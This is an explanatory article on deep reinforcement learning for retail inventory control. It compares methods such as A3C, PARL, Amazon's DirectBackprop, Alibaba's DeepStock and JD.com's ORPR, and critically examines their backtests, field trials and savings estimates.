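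Temizöz and colleagues report lower average costs than the best heuristics and earlier learning methods in all their test cases, which also include perishable goods and random lead times. Their policies stayed within 0.2% of the optimum with a single set of hyperparameters. These results address the main complaints about A3C, its accuracy and its tuning. However, no policy could cut the capped rule's cost by more than about 1.5% in the six settings in the table, because the rule was already that close to the optimum. A large retailer might want that saving, but it would have to trust its simulator to the same precision, because the method assumes that the simulated demand is right.

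### Many shops and too little stock

The gains look far larger in networks of shops. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021), a paper from IBM and New York University, studied one supplier that serves between 3 and 20 retailers, sometimes through warehouses. Sales are lost when shelves are empty, shelf space is limited, and each shipment to a retailer has a fixed cost of 50. The program has to choose all shipments at once, and their total cannot exceed the stock available.

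Their method, PARL, trains a network to estimate the future reward from each state, but it has no actor. For each decision, it uses an *integer program* to search for the shipments that maximize the immediate reward plus the network's estimate. The program can represent the network exactly because each unit is either switched off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, and one yes-or-no variable per unit is enough to encode this. The stock limits are constraints in the program, so the policy doesn't have to learn them from penalties.

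Across seven networks, PARL earned on average 14.7% more than PPO and 45% more than a base-stock policy. The researchers tuned PPO carefully, first testing over 4,700 hyperparameter combinations across the rival methods, then training ten new models with the best settings. The average gain over PPO depends heavily on one network, where PARL earned 50.6% more, and the median gain was 5.5%.

The 45% figure needs more caution because the researchers chose the base-stock targets by simulation on the assumption that the supplier never runs short, then used them in networks where it usually does. Demand averages about five units per retailer per period, so three retailers need about 15. Where the supplier made 15 units, PARL beat base-stock by 0.3%. Where it made 10, enough for two-thirds of demand, the gain was 27.6%. The gain was 52.3% with 10 retailers, where the supplier could cover about half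 of demand, and 59.9% with 20, where it could cover about 40%. In the network with an ample supplier and two warehouses, base-stock earned 1.3% more than PARL, a difference within the noise. The paper links the larger gains to more complex networks, but they also rise as supply gets scarcer. A base-stock policy tuned for scarce supply might have closed part of the gap, but the experiments did not include one.

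Still, a separate rule for each shop allocates scarce stock badly, so this is a better case for learning than a single product with ample supply. In the 2025 journal version, Harsha and colleagues also report that the learned policies come close to the performance of good heuristics in simpler settings where such heuristics exist.

Stranieri, Stella and Kouki (2024) found something similar in a smaller comparison, *Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Two-Echelon Inventory Control Systems*. They tested several algorithms on a factory warehouse that supplies up to three local warehouses, with seasonal demand. PPO consistently did best among the learning algorithms. They also recommend a much older rule, ordering a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, as a good compromise between cost and computing time.

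### When data are short

All these programs could practice in a simulator for as long as their developers liked. In one dual-sourcing run, each copy of A3C went through 4.5 million periods before it found its best policy. Rawat tested what happens with only 500 periods. His simulated chain has a retailer and an upstream supplier, each with its own stock and a one-period lead time. Demand averages five units, and customers wait when the retailer runs out, so this is not a lost-sales problem. For chains like this where customers wait, Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the optimal policy is for each stage to top up its *echelon* position, which counts its own stock and everything further down the chain.

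The average costs per period over the last 80 of the 500 periods, from 20 repeated runs, were:

| Policy | Cost per period |
|---|---|
| Optimal echelon base-stock | 6.61 |
| Learned model with planning | 8.00 |
| Separate base-stock rule at each stage | 9.84 |
| Ordering average past demand | 106.05 |
| DQN | 210.79 |

The rule that orders average past demand does badly because it doesn't adjust orders for the stock on hand. Random differences between orders and demand accumulate, and after 500 periods they typically amount to about 50 units too many or too few.

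DQN did worse still, for several reasons. It had a hundred-thousandth of the experience it gets in a full Atari run. It had to estimate the value of every pair of orders for the two stages from six numbers describing stock, shipments and backlogs. The optimal policy depends on only two quantities computed from those numbers, but DQN had no built-in way to single them out. Its estimates had not settled by the end, and always picking the order with the highest estimate tends to favor orders whose value is overestimated. Mistakes also add to costs in each later period, because excess stock stays in the warehouse and unfilled orders stay on the books.

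The learned model did much better because the program already had the right form of policy and the right summary of the state, which left much less to learn. A network predicted the next state and cost, and the program searched for the two base-stock targets that worked best in those predictions. Rawat acknowledges that this is not a clean comparison between learning a model and learning values directly. The result is better evidence for building known theory into a program.

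Even the learned model cost about 3,879 more than the optimum over the 500 periods, while the separate rules, which worked tolerably from the first day, cost 1,965 more. At the final costs, the model saves 1.84 per period over the rules, so it would need roughly another 1,040 periods to make up the difference. For a chain that orders daily, that is almost three years, during which conditions would have to stay the same.

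### Mixed results in practice

Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, who ran the A3C experiments, write in *AI in Inventory Management* (2026) that practical use has so far had "mixed results", and they describe a gap between early enthusiasm and the reality of implementation. They still consider deep reinforcement learning promising because it can handle very large numbers of states and actions and make decisions almost in real time.

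Their earlier paper explained in more detail that good heuristics depend on assumptions such as steady demand, costs proportional to quantity and fixed lead times. A company for which one of these doesn't hold may have no good rule to use, but a general method can still learn a policy. One member of the team had also used such a method at a large distribution company. The first warehouse took a lot of time and money, but later ones were much easier because the models and settings could be reused.

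The last reason seems the strongest, since a company with hundreds of warehouses can spread the first cost across them, though the paper gives no figures for that company. The argument from broken assumptions is weaker than it looks, because the capped rule still beat A3C when lead times were random, and where A3C did win, a few lines of code soon matched it. The scarce-stock networks are better evidence for that argument.

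By 2026, language models had also become a competitor to reinforcement learning on problems without a ready-made rule, because they can write one. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment based on the problems that Gijsbrechts and colleagues had used. The model receives a description of the problem and an hour of computing time to try out ideas, then returns a short program that calculates the next order from the stock and outstanding orders. A manager can read such a program, unlike a neural network.

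*SabreAgent* (2026) uses a language model in a similar way on a harder version of the lost-sales problem, in which about 30% of orders never arrive. Under a plain base-stock rule, the shop places a large replacement order when an order goes missing, and it ends up with too much stock if several delayed orders then arrive together. The language model's search settled on a capped base-stock rule.

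## Amazon: training a buying policy on replayed history

The methods that came close to the optimum on textbook problems were trained on simulated demand whose behavior researchers had chosen. A real retailer doesn't know the distribution of its demand. To avoid guessing it, Amazon's researchers take past demand and calculate what a different ordering rule would have earned.

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Deep Inventory Management*. They assume that demand is exogenous, meaning the ordering rule doesn't affect it, so the record of any past week can be used to test a new rule fairly. Stock and outstanding orders do depend on the rule, but a program can calculate them with the stock equation. The record of a Go game can't be reused this way, because if a program changes its tenth move, the opponent may answer differently and the rest of the record no longer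 applies.

Replay also needs much less data. With two possible orders a week, 19 weeks allow $2^{19}$, or 524,288, different sequences of orders, and in the worst case a general learning program needs experience on that scale. Replay scores every candidate policy on the same records. Madeka and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's backtested profit and its true expected profit shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so quadrupling the number of products halves it. The proof assumes that products have independent histories. A recession or a Christmas rush affects thousands of products at once, so 80,000 products provide less evidence than 80,000 independent histories would.

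### Filling gaps in the record

Amazon's sales records are censored like any shop's, but people still visit the web page of an item that is out of stock, and Madeka and colleagues use those visits to estimate demand:

$$\tilde d_t=\text{sales}_t+C\times(\text{page views while out of stock})_t.$$

Here $C$ is the share of page views that lead to a purchase when the item is available. Suppose 600 views led to 30 sales before the item ran out, so $C$ is 5%. If the page got another 400 views afterwards, the formula adds 20 units to the 30 sold, for an estimated demand of 50 that week.

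The simulator also replays selling prices and purchase costs. It treats the selling price as exogenous because Amazon matches competitors' prices. It draws lead times from a forecast because the log has no lead times for weeks without an order.

### Training by differentiating the profit

One network decides each week how much of every product to order. Its inputs include stock, outstanding orders, past demand, page views, prices and how close public holidays are. The program scales the network's output by the product's recent average demand so that the same network can handle slow and fast sellers.

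To train the network, the program runs it through the recorded weeks of a batch of products and adds up the profit (revenue minus purchase costs). Each step of this calculation is a simple operation, such as adding two numbers or taking the smaller one, so software can apply the chain rule backwards through all the weeks to find how a slight change in each weight would change the total profit. The program moves the weights a little in the direction that raises profit and goes on to the next batch. Madeka and colleagues call the method DirectBackprop, after backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks.

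Two weeks and one weight are enough to show the calculation. Let the policy be a base-stock rule with target $\theta$, let the shelf start empty, and let goods arrive at once. Each unit costs $c$ and sells for $p$. The orders are $q_1=\theta$ and $q_2=\theta-y_2$, where $y_2$ is the stock left after the first week. The total profit is

$$J=p\min(d_1,q_1)-c\,q_1+p\min(d_2,\,y_2+q_2)-c\,q_2,$$

and its derivative is

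$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=(p\,s_1-c)\frac{dq_1}{d\theta}+p\,s_2\left(\frac{dy_2}{d\theta}+\frac{dq_2}{d\theta}\right)-c\,\frac{dq_2}{d\theta},$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if demand exceeds stock in week $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target is 10, the price is 10, the cost is 6, and demand is 7 in the first week and 12 in the second. Three units remain after the first week, so $s_1=0$. Raising the target by one unit costs 6, and the extra unit stays on the shelf, which raises $y_2$ by one and leaves the second order unchanged. In the second week the item sells out and the extra unit brings in 10, so the derivative is $-6+10=4$. This matches the change in total profit, which is 68 with a target of 10 and 72 with a target of 11. For another product with demands of 7 and 8, the extra unit never sells and the derivative is −6. The average over the two products is −1, so the program would lower the target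 slightly.

Policy-gradient methods such as A3C and PPO have to infer from noisy profits which orders helped, whereas DirectBackprop uses the derivative of profit to credit each order with the sales it made possible. But DirectBackprop needs a simulator with known rules and profits that change smoothly with the order. A fixed charge per shipment, like the 50 in Harsha and colleagues' networks, gives it no useful gradient, because the charge is the same for 20 units as for 21.

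### The backtest and the first live test

Madeka and colleagues trained on 104 weeks of data starting in April 2017 and backtested on the following 19 weeks, using 80,000 products. The table shows each policy's profit as a percentage of what a policy with perfect foresight would have earned. The simulation started from either Amazon's actual stock or the stock a newsvendor policy would have left.

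| Policy | Actual stock | Newsvendor stock |
|---|---|---|
| DirectBackprop | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| Augmented random search | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Adjusted newsvendor rule | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| A3C | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| Newsvendor | 61.6 | 65.5 |

When the simulation started from the newsvendor's stock, DirectBackprop earned 21% more than the newsvendor policy by these figures, though the paper's text gives 23%. The adjusted rule, which orders two and a half times the newsvendor target divided by the product's average lead time, closed almost two-thirds of that gap without any learning. Augmented random search, which tries random changes to the weights, beat DirectBackprop when the simulation started from actual stock. The test weeks ran from spring to August 2019, so they didn't include the Christmas season. DirectBackprop isn't always the best method, since Rawat reports that a modified DDPG beat a differentiable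 simulator in Alibaba's offline tests.

In the live test, Amazon randomly split 10,000 products between DirectBackprop and its production system, a newsvendor policy, for 26 weeks. Products on the learned policy held about 12% less inventory, with a margin of error of six points, and revenue did not change significantly. Earning the same revenue from less stock saves a retailer cash and space. But Madeka and colleagues give no confidence interval for revenue, so a loss of a percent or so could have gone undetected. They also don't report profit, stockout rates, the test dates or any dollar amounts.

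### Checks against known answers

Amazon's baselines are internal, so outsiders can't judge how strong they were. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks*, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) tested the same kind of training on problems where they could calculate the optimum or a bound on it. They call this method hindsight differentiable policy optimization and state three conditions for it: known rules for stock and costs, recorded scenarios, and costs that vary smoothly with the orders.

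Alvo and colleagues tried 12 hyperparameter combinations on the six lost-sales settings where A3C's best runs had cost at least 3% more than the optimum. Even the worst run was within 0.25% of the optimum, which matches or beats the capped base-stock rule in every setting. Training to within 1% of the optimum took less than ten minutes.

The method also worked when a warehouse passed all its stock on to 3 to 10 stores. The average cost was at most 0.15% above the optimum, although Alvo and colleagues kept the best of three runs because some did noticeably worse. An ordinary neural network needed many demand histories and got worse as stores were added, but one designed around the similarity of the stores' decisions still did well with four histories and up to fifty stores. Needing less data matters for smaller retailers, which don't have Amazon's hundreds of thousands of products to learn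 from.

Maggiar and colleagues trained one network across many products with different costs, giving it a single demand history per product, as a real retailer would have. On several classic problems, including perishable goods and a choice between two suppliers, the network learned policies with properties that theorists had derived earlier. For example, it ordered less when more stock was on hand or on its way. The researchers then penalized the network during training for violating such properties. In an example with realistic demand data, this improved results on products the network hadn't seen. A network that chose orders directly also beat the usual two-step approach of forecasting demand and then optimizing the order, since a forecasting model is trained for accuracy rather than profit.

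### When orders change the record

This method assumes that orders don't affect demand, prices or deliveries. Stockouts make that assumption less accurate. The page-view correction is wrong if an unavailable item drops in the search results, or if the same customer checks its page repeatedly. Madeka and colleagues prove that errors in the filled-in data carry over to the estimated profit, and that adding more products doesn't remove them. Customers may also switch to a similar item when the one they want is out of stock. Sales of the second item then include people who came for the first, and a replay that keeps both in stock counts those people twice.

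Replay is less reliable for promotions if the retailer cuts prices to clear excess stock. Suppose a shop ordered too many garden chairs and sold 300 in a week at half price. In replay, a policy that ordered fewer chairs would still face demand for 300 at half price, although the shop would then have had no reason to cut the price. A network could learn to stock up for promotions that its own orders would have prevented. Amazon's price matching avoids this problem only as long as competitors, and not Amazon's own stock, determine the price.

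What a supplier delivers depends on the order. An order for 100 units may bring only 75, or arrive in several shipments, and many suppliers require minimum quantities or full cases. The original simulator assumed that every order arrived in full. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) replaced this assumption with a neural network that generates possible delivery sequences for an order of a given size. In a backtest with the new simulator, a policy trained on the old simulator earned 9.6% more than a newsvendor policy, while one trained on the new simulator earned 17.8% more than the newsvendor policy. The latter had an advantage because it was trained and tested in the same simulator.

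Andaz and colleagues also report three live trials against the production base-stock policy, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The first is the trial Madeka and colleagues described, though the inventory figure is somewhat different. The other two used the new simulator.

| Change from the production policy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
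| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not significant |
| Sales | not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In the first trial, the learned policy ordered nearly a third more units but held less stock, with no significant change in sales. Suppliers probably never delivered many of the extra units. Trial 3 is the fairest comparison, because the researchers chose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. The live gains in reward were 15% to 20% as large as the 17.8% gain in the backtest. This is only a rough measure of how much of the backtest gain carried over to live use, because the tests covered different periods and the baselines may have differed.

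During Trial 3, the delivery model was about as accurate for products on the new policy as for those on the old one, so it could predict deliveries for orders that the old policy would not have placed. But it assumes that a supplier's available stock doesn't depend on Amazon's orders. A supplier might behave differently once the new policy covered all its products, for instance by holding goods back from a customer that regularly orders more than it needs.

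### Sharing a warehouse

Limited space also breaks the assumption, because an order for one product takes room from the others. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) handles this by charging each product a price for the space it uses. Suppose the price is 0.20 per unit per week. A product that earns 3 per unit and sells within a week is still worth ordering, but one that earns 1 and sits for ten weeks is not, because storing it costs 2. The policy can then set each product's order separately again. A second network, the neural coordinator, forecasts the prices that will keep total stock within the space available.

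Amazon has only one history of its own warehouse limits, so the researchers generated 100 artificial histories and replayed demand for 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023. Starting from actual stock and outstanding orders, the learned policy with the coordinator exceeded the limit by 2.4% on average, compared with 5.3% for a base-stock policy with conventional capacity planning. The learned policy also earned about 1.6% more. It still exceeded the limit by more than 10% in about one week in nine, though many of the artificial limits were tighter than a real retailer would accept.

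The trouble arises partly because the method keeps only the *expected* total within the limit. If the average is exactly at the limit, actual stock can exceed it about half the time. Two papers look for stricter guarantees. *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* (2026), which has an Amazon co-author, formulates limits that must hold on every path demand might take. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) adds that penalties can't guarantee that each order is feasible, and that scaling orders down works for one limit but not for several that interact.

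Amazon's product range also changes constantly, and coordinators trained on one mix are inaccurate for another. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, give the coordinator a compact summary of the current mix. In simulations with large shifts between slow and fast sellers, this cut capacity violations by 20% to 51%. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to coordinate 500,000.

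### How closely the replay matches reality

The original simulator tracks one national stock figure per product. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) points out that one figure is not enough once a policy decides how much to hold in each region, because the simulator must then predict which warehouse will serve each customer. Amazon's production software could calculate this, but is too slow for the billions of simulated runs that training needs. The researchers therefore trained a network to make this prediction, which has to stay accurate for stock placements that Amazon has never tried.

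Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, compared the replay simulator with two real deployments, a year-long randomized one with about 20,000 products and a three-month one with about 100,000. Even when the simulator was given the actual demand, its weekly totals for arriving goods were off by an average of 13.2% in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second. In the first, real orders were about 70% as large as simulated ones, and simulated orders for individual products explained only 24% of the variation in real orders, compared with 92% for sales and 81% for inventory. Sales matched closely partly because the simulator replays recorded demand.

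The flawed simulator was still useful for planning warehouse capacity. Before a new policy starts, the only real data on arriving goods come from older policies. Training a forecaster on simulated runs of the new policy instead of the older data lowered its error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first deployment and by 12.5 to 18.7 in the second. Correcting the forecasts with the first weeks of real arrivals lowered the error by up to another 2.5 points.

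## Alibaba's Tmall: one learned policy for a million stock positions

Like Amazon, Alibaba trains its buying policy on replayed sales records, but it uses a different learning method. On its marketplace Tmall, the company itself buys and sells over 100,000 products, which it stores in about 20 main warehouses. Each of the more than a million combinations of product and warehouse needs a new ordering decision every few days. Since October 2025, a single neural network has made all of these decisions. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved to this system.

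They tested Amazon's method of training by gradients, which they call the *differentiable simulator*, but chose the actor-critic method DDPG instead. Unmodified DDPG did badly on Alibaba's data, so they changed what the network's output means.

### What the network sees and how Alibaba scores it

The state has two parts. One lists the stock on hand and every delivery on its way, by day of arrival. The other holds 190 numbers about the product, such as its category, supplier, profit margin, demand forecasts, upcoming promotions and recent social media trends. Alibaba typically reviews each product every four or seven days, and goods arrive five or seven days after an order.

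In the newsvendor example, each missed sale and each leftover unit had a cost. Those costs are hard to set, and missed sales go unrecorded, so Alibaba tracks two other quantities. The *stockout rate* is the share of days that end out of stock. The *turnover time* is the average stock at the end of the day divided by average daily sales, so a product that averages 300 units in stock and sells 20 a day has a turnover time of 15 days. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, in which one percentage point of stockout rate counts as much as about two days of turnover time.

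The stockout rate counts days, so a day when one customer couldn't buy the product counts as much as a day when a thousand couldn't. Turnover time is also hard to use in reinforcement learning because it is a ratio of two averages, which can't be split into daily rewards. Alibaba approximates it by penalizing each order for the turnover time between its arrival and the next order's.

### A target and a set of multipliers

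The first change makes the network output a target for total stock, including goods on their way, instead of an order quantity. The base-stock formula then turns the target into an order. The network sets a new target for each product at each review, whereas a plain base-stock policy keeps one fixed target. In their slides, Xie and colleagues use the example of a product that sells exactly 10 units every period and whose orders arrive immediately. To order well, an ordinary network must output 0 when the stock is 10 or 11, 1 when it is 9, and 2 when it is 8. With the formula, it can output 10 every time.

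The second change deals with scale, since one product may sell 10 units a week and another 10,000. The network outputs five coefficients $k_1,\dots,k_5$, and the formula multiplies them by demand figures:

$$k_1f_1+k_2f_2+k_3f_3+k_4f_4+k_5.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the product's short-term and long-term past demand, and $f_3$ and $f_4$ are forecasts over a short and a long horizon. A coefficient of 1.5 on recent weekly demand gives 15 units for the slow product and 15,000 for the fast one, so the network can apply what it learns from one product to another. DeepStock combines the two changes. It uses the weighted sum as the target and subtracts total stock from it.

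Xie and colleagues call these changes *policy regularizations*, but the changes don't rule out any policy. If the best order is 7 units when total stock is 40, the network can output a target of 47. Because the stock level is one of its inputs, the network could learn to cancel the subtraction and produce any order quantity.

The formulas do change which policies are easy to find. Before a network learns to respond to stock levels, its output is roughly constant. If that output is an order quantity, the shop keeps buying while its warehouse fills up. If it is a target stock level, the shop already follows a crude but sensible base-stock rule, and training only has to improve the target. DDPG also benefits because the formula keeps stock in a narrow range, so the critic trains on the same situations repeatedly and its estimates settle sooner. In one simulated test, the critic's error was consistently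 lower over the first 10,000 steps. At Amazon, Maggiar and colleagues also used inventory theory in training, but through a penalty, which adds a setting to tune.

### How much tuning the formulas save

DDPG and PPO each have at least ten hyperparameters that can determine whether training succeeds. To measure how much tuning they need, Xie and colleagues created 20 artificial demand histories of about a month each. They trained policies on ten and used the other ten for *validation*, comparing the trained policies to decide which settings to keep. A search program tried 50 configurations per method. Plain DDPG needed 17 configurations to outperform the differentiable simulator, and plain PPO needed 32. With the base-stock formula, DDPG needed 11 and PPO needed 7.

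Two features of this test favor the formula. First, customers in the artificial data wait for out-of-stock goods, whereas Tmall's customers leave. When customers wait, a base-stock rule with a changing target is exactly optimal, so the formula gives the network the right form of the answer. Second, the differentiable simulator performed poorly in this test. Even with the formula, its cost on fresh data was 26% above the optimum, compared with 8% for DDPG and 3% for PPO. It performed best in another artificial setting, where each day's demand depended on the previous day's.

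In a harder test on its own data, Alibaba trained on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024, validated on 5,000 more, and tested on 5,000 from February to April 2025. One DDPG training run took about 24 hours, and each version got ten runs in sequence. The table shows each version's difference from DDPG with both formulas, so positive numbers are worse. The last column converts the stockout figure to days, at two days per point, and adds the turnover figure.

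| Method | Formulas | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG | Target | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG | Coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator | Target | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |
| Differentiable simulator | Coefficients | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.3 |
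| Differentiable simulator | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.1 |

Plain DDPG's stockout rate was 10.1 percentage points higher even though it held six more days of inventory, so it must have been buying too much of some products and too little of others. A company that spent ten days tuning it would reasonably have concluded that Amazon's method was better. With both formulas, DDPG moved ahead, but it leads the best version of the differentiable simulator by only 1.6 days. That lead depends on how the two measures are weighted. If a point of stockout rate were worth less than about 1.3 days, the differentiable simulator with a target would be ahead. The paper reports one figure per version and no margin of error, so the final ranking is not settled. DDPG's improvement over its plain version is far too large to be explained by the weighting.

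### A validation score better than perfect

With very little data, the differentiable simulator's validation score was also misleading. In one artificial setting, Xie and colleagues had ten demand histories, five for training and five for validation. On the validation histories, the best plain version cost 5.2% less than the benchmark, their estimate of the lowest cost any policy could reach on average. On 100 fresh test histories, it cost 9.5% more. No policy can beat the optimum on average, so the search had found settings that happened to suit the five validation histories. DDPG with the base-stock formula cost 1.7% more than the benchmark in validation and 8.3% more on the test histories, so choosing by validation score would have picked the wrong method. The true gaps may be a little smaller, because the researchers estimated the benchmark by training on the test histories.

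Xie and colleagues attribute the differentiable simulator's weaker results to how it learns. It minimizes the total cost of each recorded history, so it can fit the quirks of a few histories. DDPG's critic learns from single steps and can apply what it learns from one day to another. Training on more products reduces the problem. In a simpler setting with 129 days of data, the differentiable simulator's cost was 8.3% above the optimum with five training products and 1.8% above it with twenty. Amazon, with its hundreds of thousands of products, therefore faces much less risk of this. The explanation doesn't obviously account for DDPG's lead on Alibaba's 55,000 histories, and they say the reasons there may differ.

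### Three measurements in the field

Alibaba started the project in June 2023 and ran a pilot in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products. A difference-in-differences comparison with the other 90% showed turnover time falling by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83 percentage points. The company picked problem products with a lot of room for improvement instead of assigning products at random, although the slides call the pilot an A/B test.

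That choice can produce an apparent gain through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme cases to become more ordinary without any intervention. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the same effect in medicine, where patients tend to seek treatment when their symptoms peak and then improve whether or not the treatment works. Suppose the pilot products usually carry 60 days of stock but carried 70 when managers chose them, because several large deliveries had just arrived. As those goods sell, stock falls back to 60 days under any policy. If the other products stay at 40 days throughout, difference-in-differences will show a ten-day improvement that the new policy did not cause.

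How much of the 9.53 days arose this way depends on how long the products had been doing badly, which the paper doesn't report. If they had done badly for a year, chance would explain little of it. Even then, the figure would describe only the worst tenth of the range, where any competent change might help. Alibaba could have separated the policy's effect from chance by randomly assigning half of the problem products to the new policy.

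In April 2025 the company extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Few products remained for comparison, so it simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the actual review dates and delivery delays. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, turnover time fell by about four days for the best sellers and 0.64 days for the slowest. Part of the domestic improvement is due to the old system being weaker there, since it used a faster, cruder search to handle the large number of domestic products.

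This comparison is more useful than the pilot because it covers nearly the whole range, but it sets a real result against a simulated one. If the simulation overstated the old system's turnover by one day, the gain on imported products would vanish and the domestic gain would halve. Amazon's checks on its own replay simulator showed that such errors are a real possibility. Alibaba could have measured its simulation error by also simulating the new policy for April and comparing the result with what happened.

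The April result is consistent with the pilot but doesn't confirm it. If a tenth of imported products gained 9.53 days and the rest gained nothing, the simple average would be 0.95 days, close to the one day that Alibaba found. A gain of one day on every product would also produce that result.

The third measurement is the largest and the weakest. In July and August 2025, the turnover time of imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, and the company told the researchers that stockouts had not become noticeably worse. The comparison had no control group. Xie and colleagues chose months without major promotions, but they acknowledge that many other things could have changed in a year. They offer the comparison mainly as evidence that the policy stays stable when Alibaba retrains it.

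### Checking the savings estimate

Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced its inventory by 350 million RMB (about $50 million), or 7% of an assumed average of 5 billion RMB, and that this saves about 13.3 million RMB (over $1.8 million) a year. The dollar figures come from Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches. A 7% reduction is equivalent to cutting turnover time by one day if it was about 14 days before, or by two days if it was about 29. Both starting points are plausible for a general retailer, but Alibaba keeps its actual turnover times confidential.

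The annual saving of 13.3 million RMB is 3.8% of the value of the released stock, a reasonable cost of capital. It excludes both the savings on warehouse space, spoilage and markdowns, which fall when stock falls, and the cost of building and running the system. The estimate depends entirely on the April comparison, so any error in the simulation carries over to it. Spread over a million stock positions, the saving is about 13 RMB per position per year, or less than two dollars, so a learned policy is worth its cost only if one model can serve a very large number of positions.

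Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning systems could not manage all products with one policy. The company had to sort products into groups and maintain separate data, networks and tuning for each, which took a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. The conventional method, which forecasts demand and then calculates an order, needed only engineers and one or two scientists, so Alibaba kept using it for a large part of its range.

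### Running the policy

Alibaba aims to retrain the network every six weeks on the most recent 90 days of data. This keeps the policy close to current demand, but training data from August to October doesn't include the Double 11 sale in November, the largest shopping event in the Chinese calendar. The network receives information about upcoming promotions, but it can learn how to use that information only from promotions in its 90-day window. None of the three field measurements covers November.

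Some of the demand figures in the training data are also estimates. When a product sells out during the day, Alibaba extrapolates its demand from the time at which it ran out. For example, if a product normally makes 40% of its daily sales by noon and sells its last unit at noon after 30 sales, the estimate is 75. Amazon uses page views for the same purpose. Extrapolation will overstate demand if the product sold out because of a short burst of interest. Xie and colleagues take the policy's success in use as a sign that the estimates are good enough. This evidence is indirect, since a policy can beat an older system even if it learned from biased demand estimates.

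Operators can read the policy, as Rawat says, but only in part. A buyer can see that the network's target is 1,200 units in total and compare that with the forecast, which is more than a bare order quantity would allow, but not why the target is 1,200, because the network computes it from 190 inputs and may have up to billions of parameters. The target may also change with the stock level, since nothing prevents the network from making it do so. Rawat cautions that the evidence comes from the company's own project and that nobody has audited it independently. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, named the project a finalist for its 2025 Wagner Prize.

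### The earlier contest with human buyers

Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for some of its orders since 2020. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares an earlier system, whose orders were final, with the company's buyers, who until then could overrule any algorithm's recommendation. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the comparison at Tmall ran from August 2020 to November 2021, and by its end algorithms were ordering more than half of the products.

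The more advanced version treated the supplier as a second player. It learned how delivery times and quantities change with order size through *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to what the other has done so far. For instance, an order twice the normal size might take 30% longer and arrive 20% less complete. During China's COVID-19 lockdowns, human buyers placed much larger orders, but their products still sold out more often because suppliers took longer to fill large orders when every retailer wanted stock at once. The algorithm adapted to the change in suppliers' behavior and ordered less aggressively.

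Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms had fewer stockouts and lower inventories than the buyers. According to Chicago Booth, the algorithms were best suited to slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes. One buyer might have been responsible for thousands of products, so these goods probably got little attention, and the algorithms' advantage over a careful buyer may be smaller. The researchers estimated that for goods with $10 million in daily sales, the supplier-aware version would add $31 million a year to profit and the simpler one $19 million. Both estimates are far larger than DeepStock's saving, which counts only the cost of capital.

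DeepStock trains without a model of the supplier, in a simulator that assumes every order arrives in full after a fixed delay. Xie and colleagues found that training well on a simple model helped more than modeling deliveries in detail. The policy worked in April 2025 with real, irregular deliveries. The researchers don't report how it would behave in another lockdown.

### JD.com's pilot and its two sets of results

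JD.com, another large Chinese online retailer, builds inventory theory into the training instead of the network's output. In *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an optimization model first replays past demand to find the number of days of stock to order in each product category that minimizes inventory while keeping lost sales under a limit. A neural network learns to imitate those answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the network. The reward gives equal weight to how close an order is to the reference answer and whether it beats that answer in simulation on both turnover and lost sales. The network has 0.93 million parameters, and the reinforcement learning stage takes five to six hours on one graphics processor.

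JD.com tried the system in September 2025 on 331 snack products, or 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. Managers chose the products, favoring those whose orders people rarely changed by hand. Zhao and colleagues selected a control group of products still on the old system, matched on demand and turnover time. They also ran a difference-in-differences comparison against September 2024.

| Measure | Matched comparison | Difference-in-differences |
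|---|---|---|
| Turnover time | −5.27 days | −4.07 days |
| In-stock rate | +2.29 points | +0.47 points |
| Holding cost | −29.95% | +3.7%, against +22.05% for the control group |

The paper's abstract gives the matched figures. Allowing for differences that already existed a year earlier removes four-fifths of the gain in the in-stock rate (the share of days without a stockout). Alibaba treats one percentage point of in-stock rate as equivalent to two days, so the total improvement falls from 9.9 days to 5.0. The treated products' holding cost grew 18 percentage points less than the control group's, leaving it about 15% lower than if it had followed the control group's trend.

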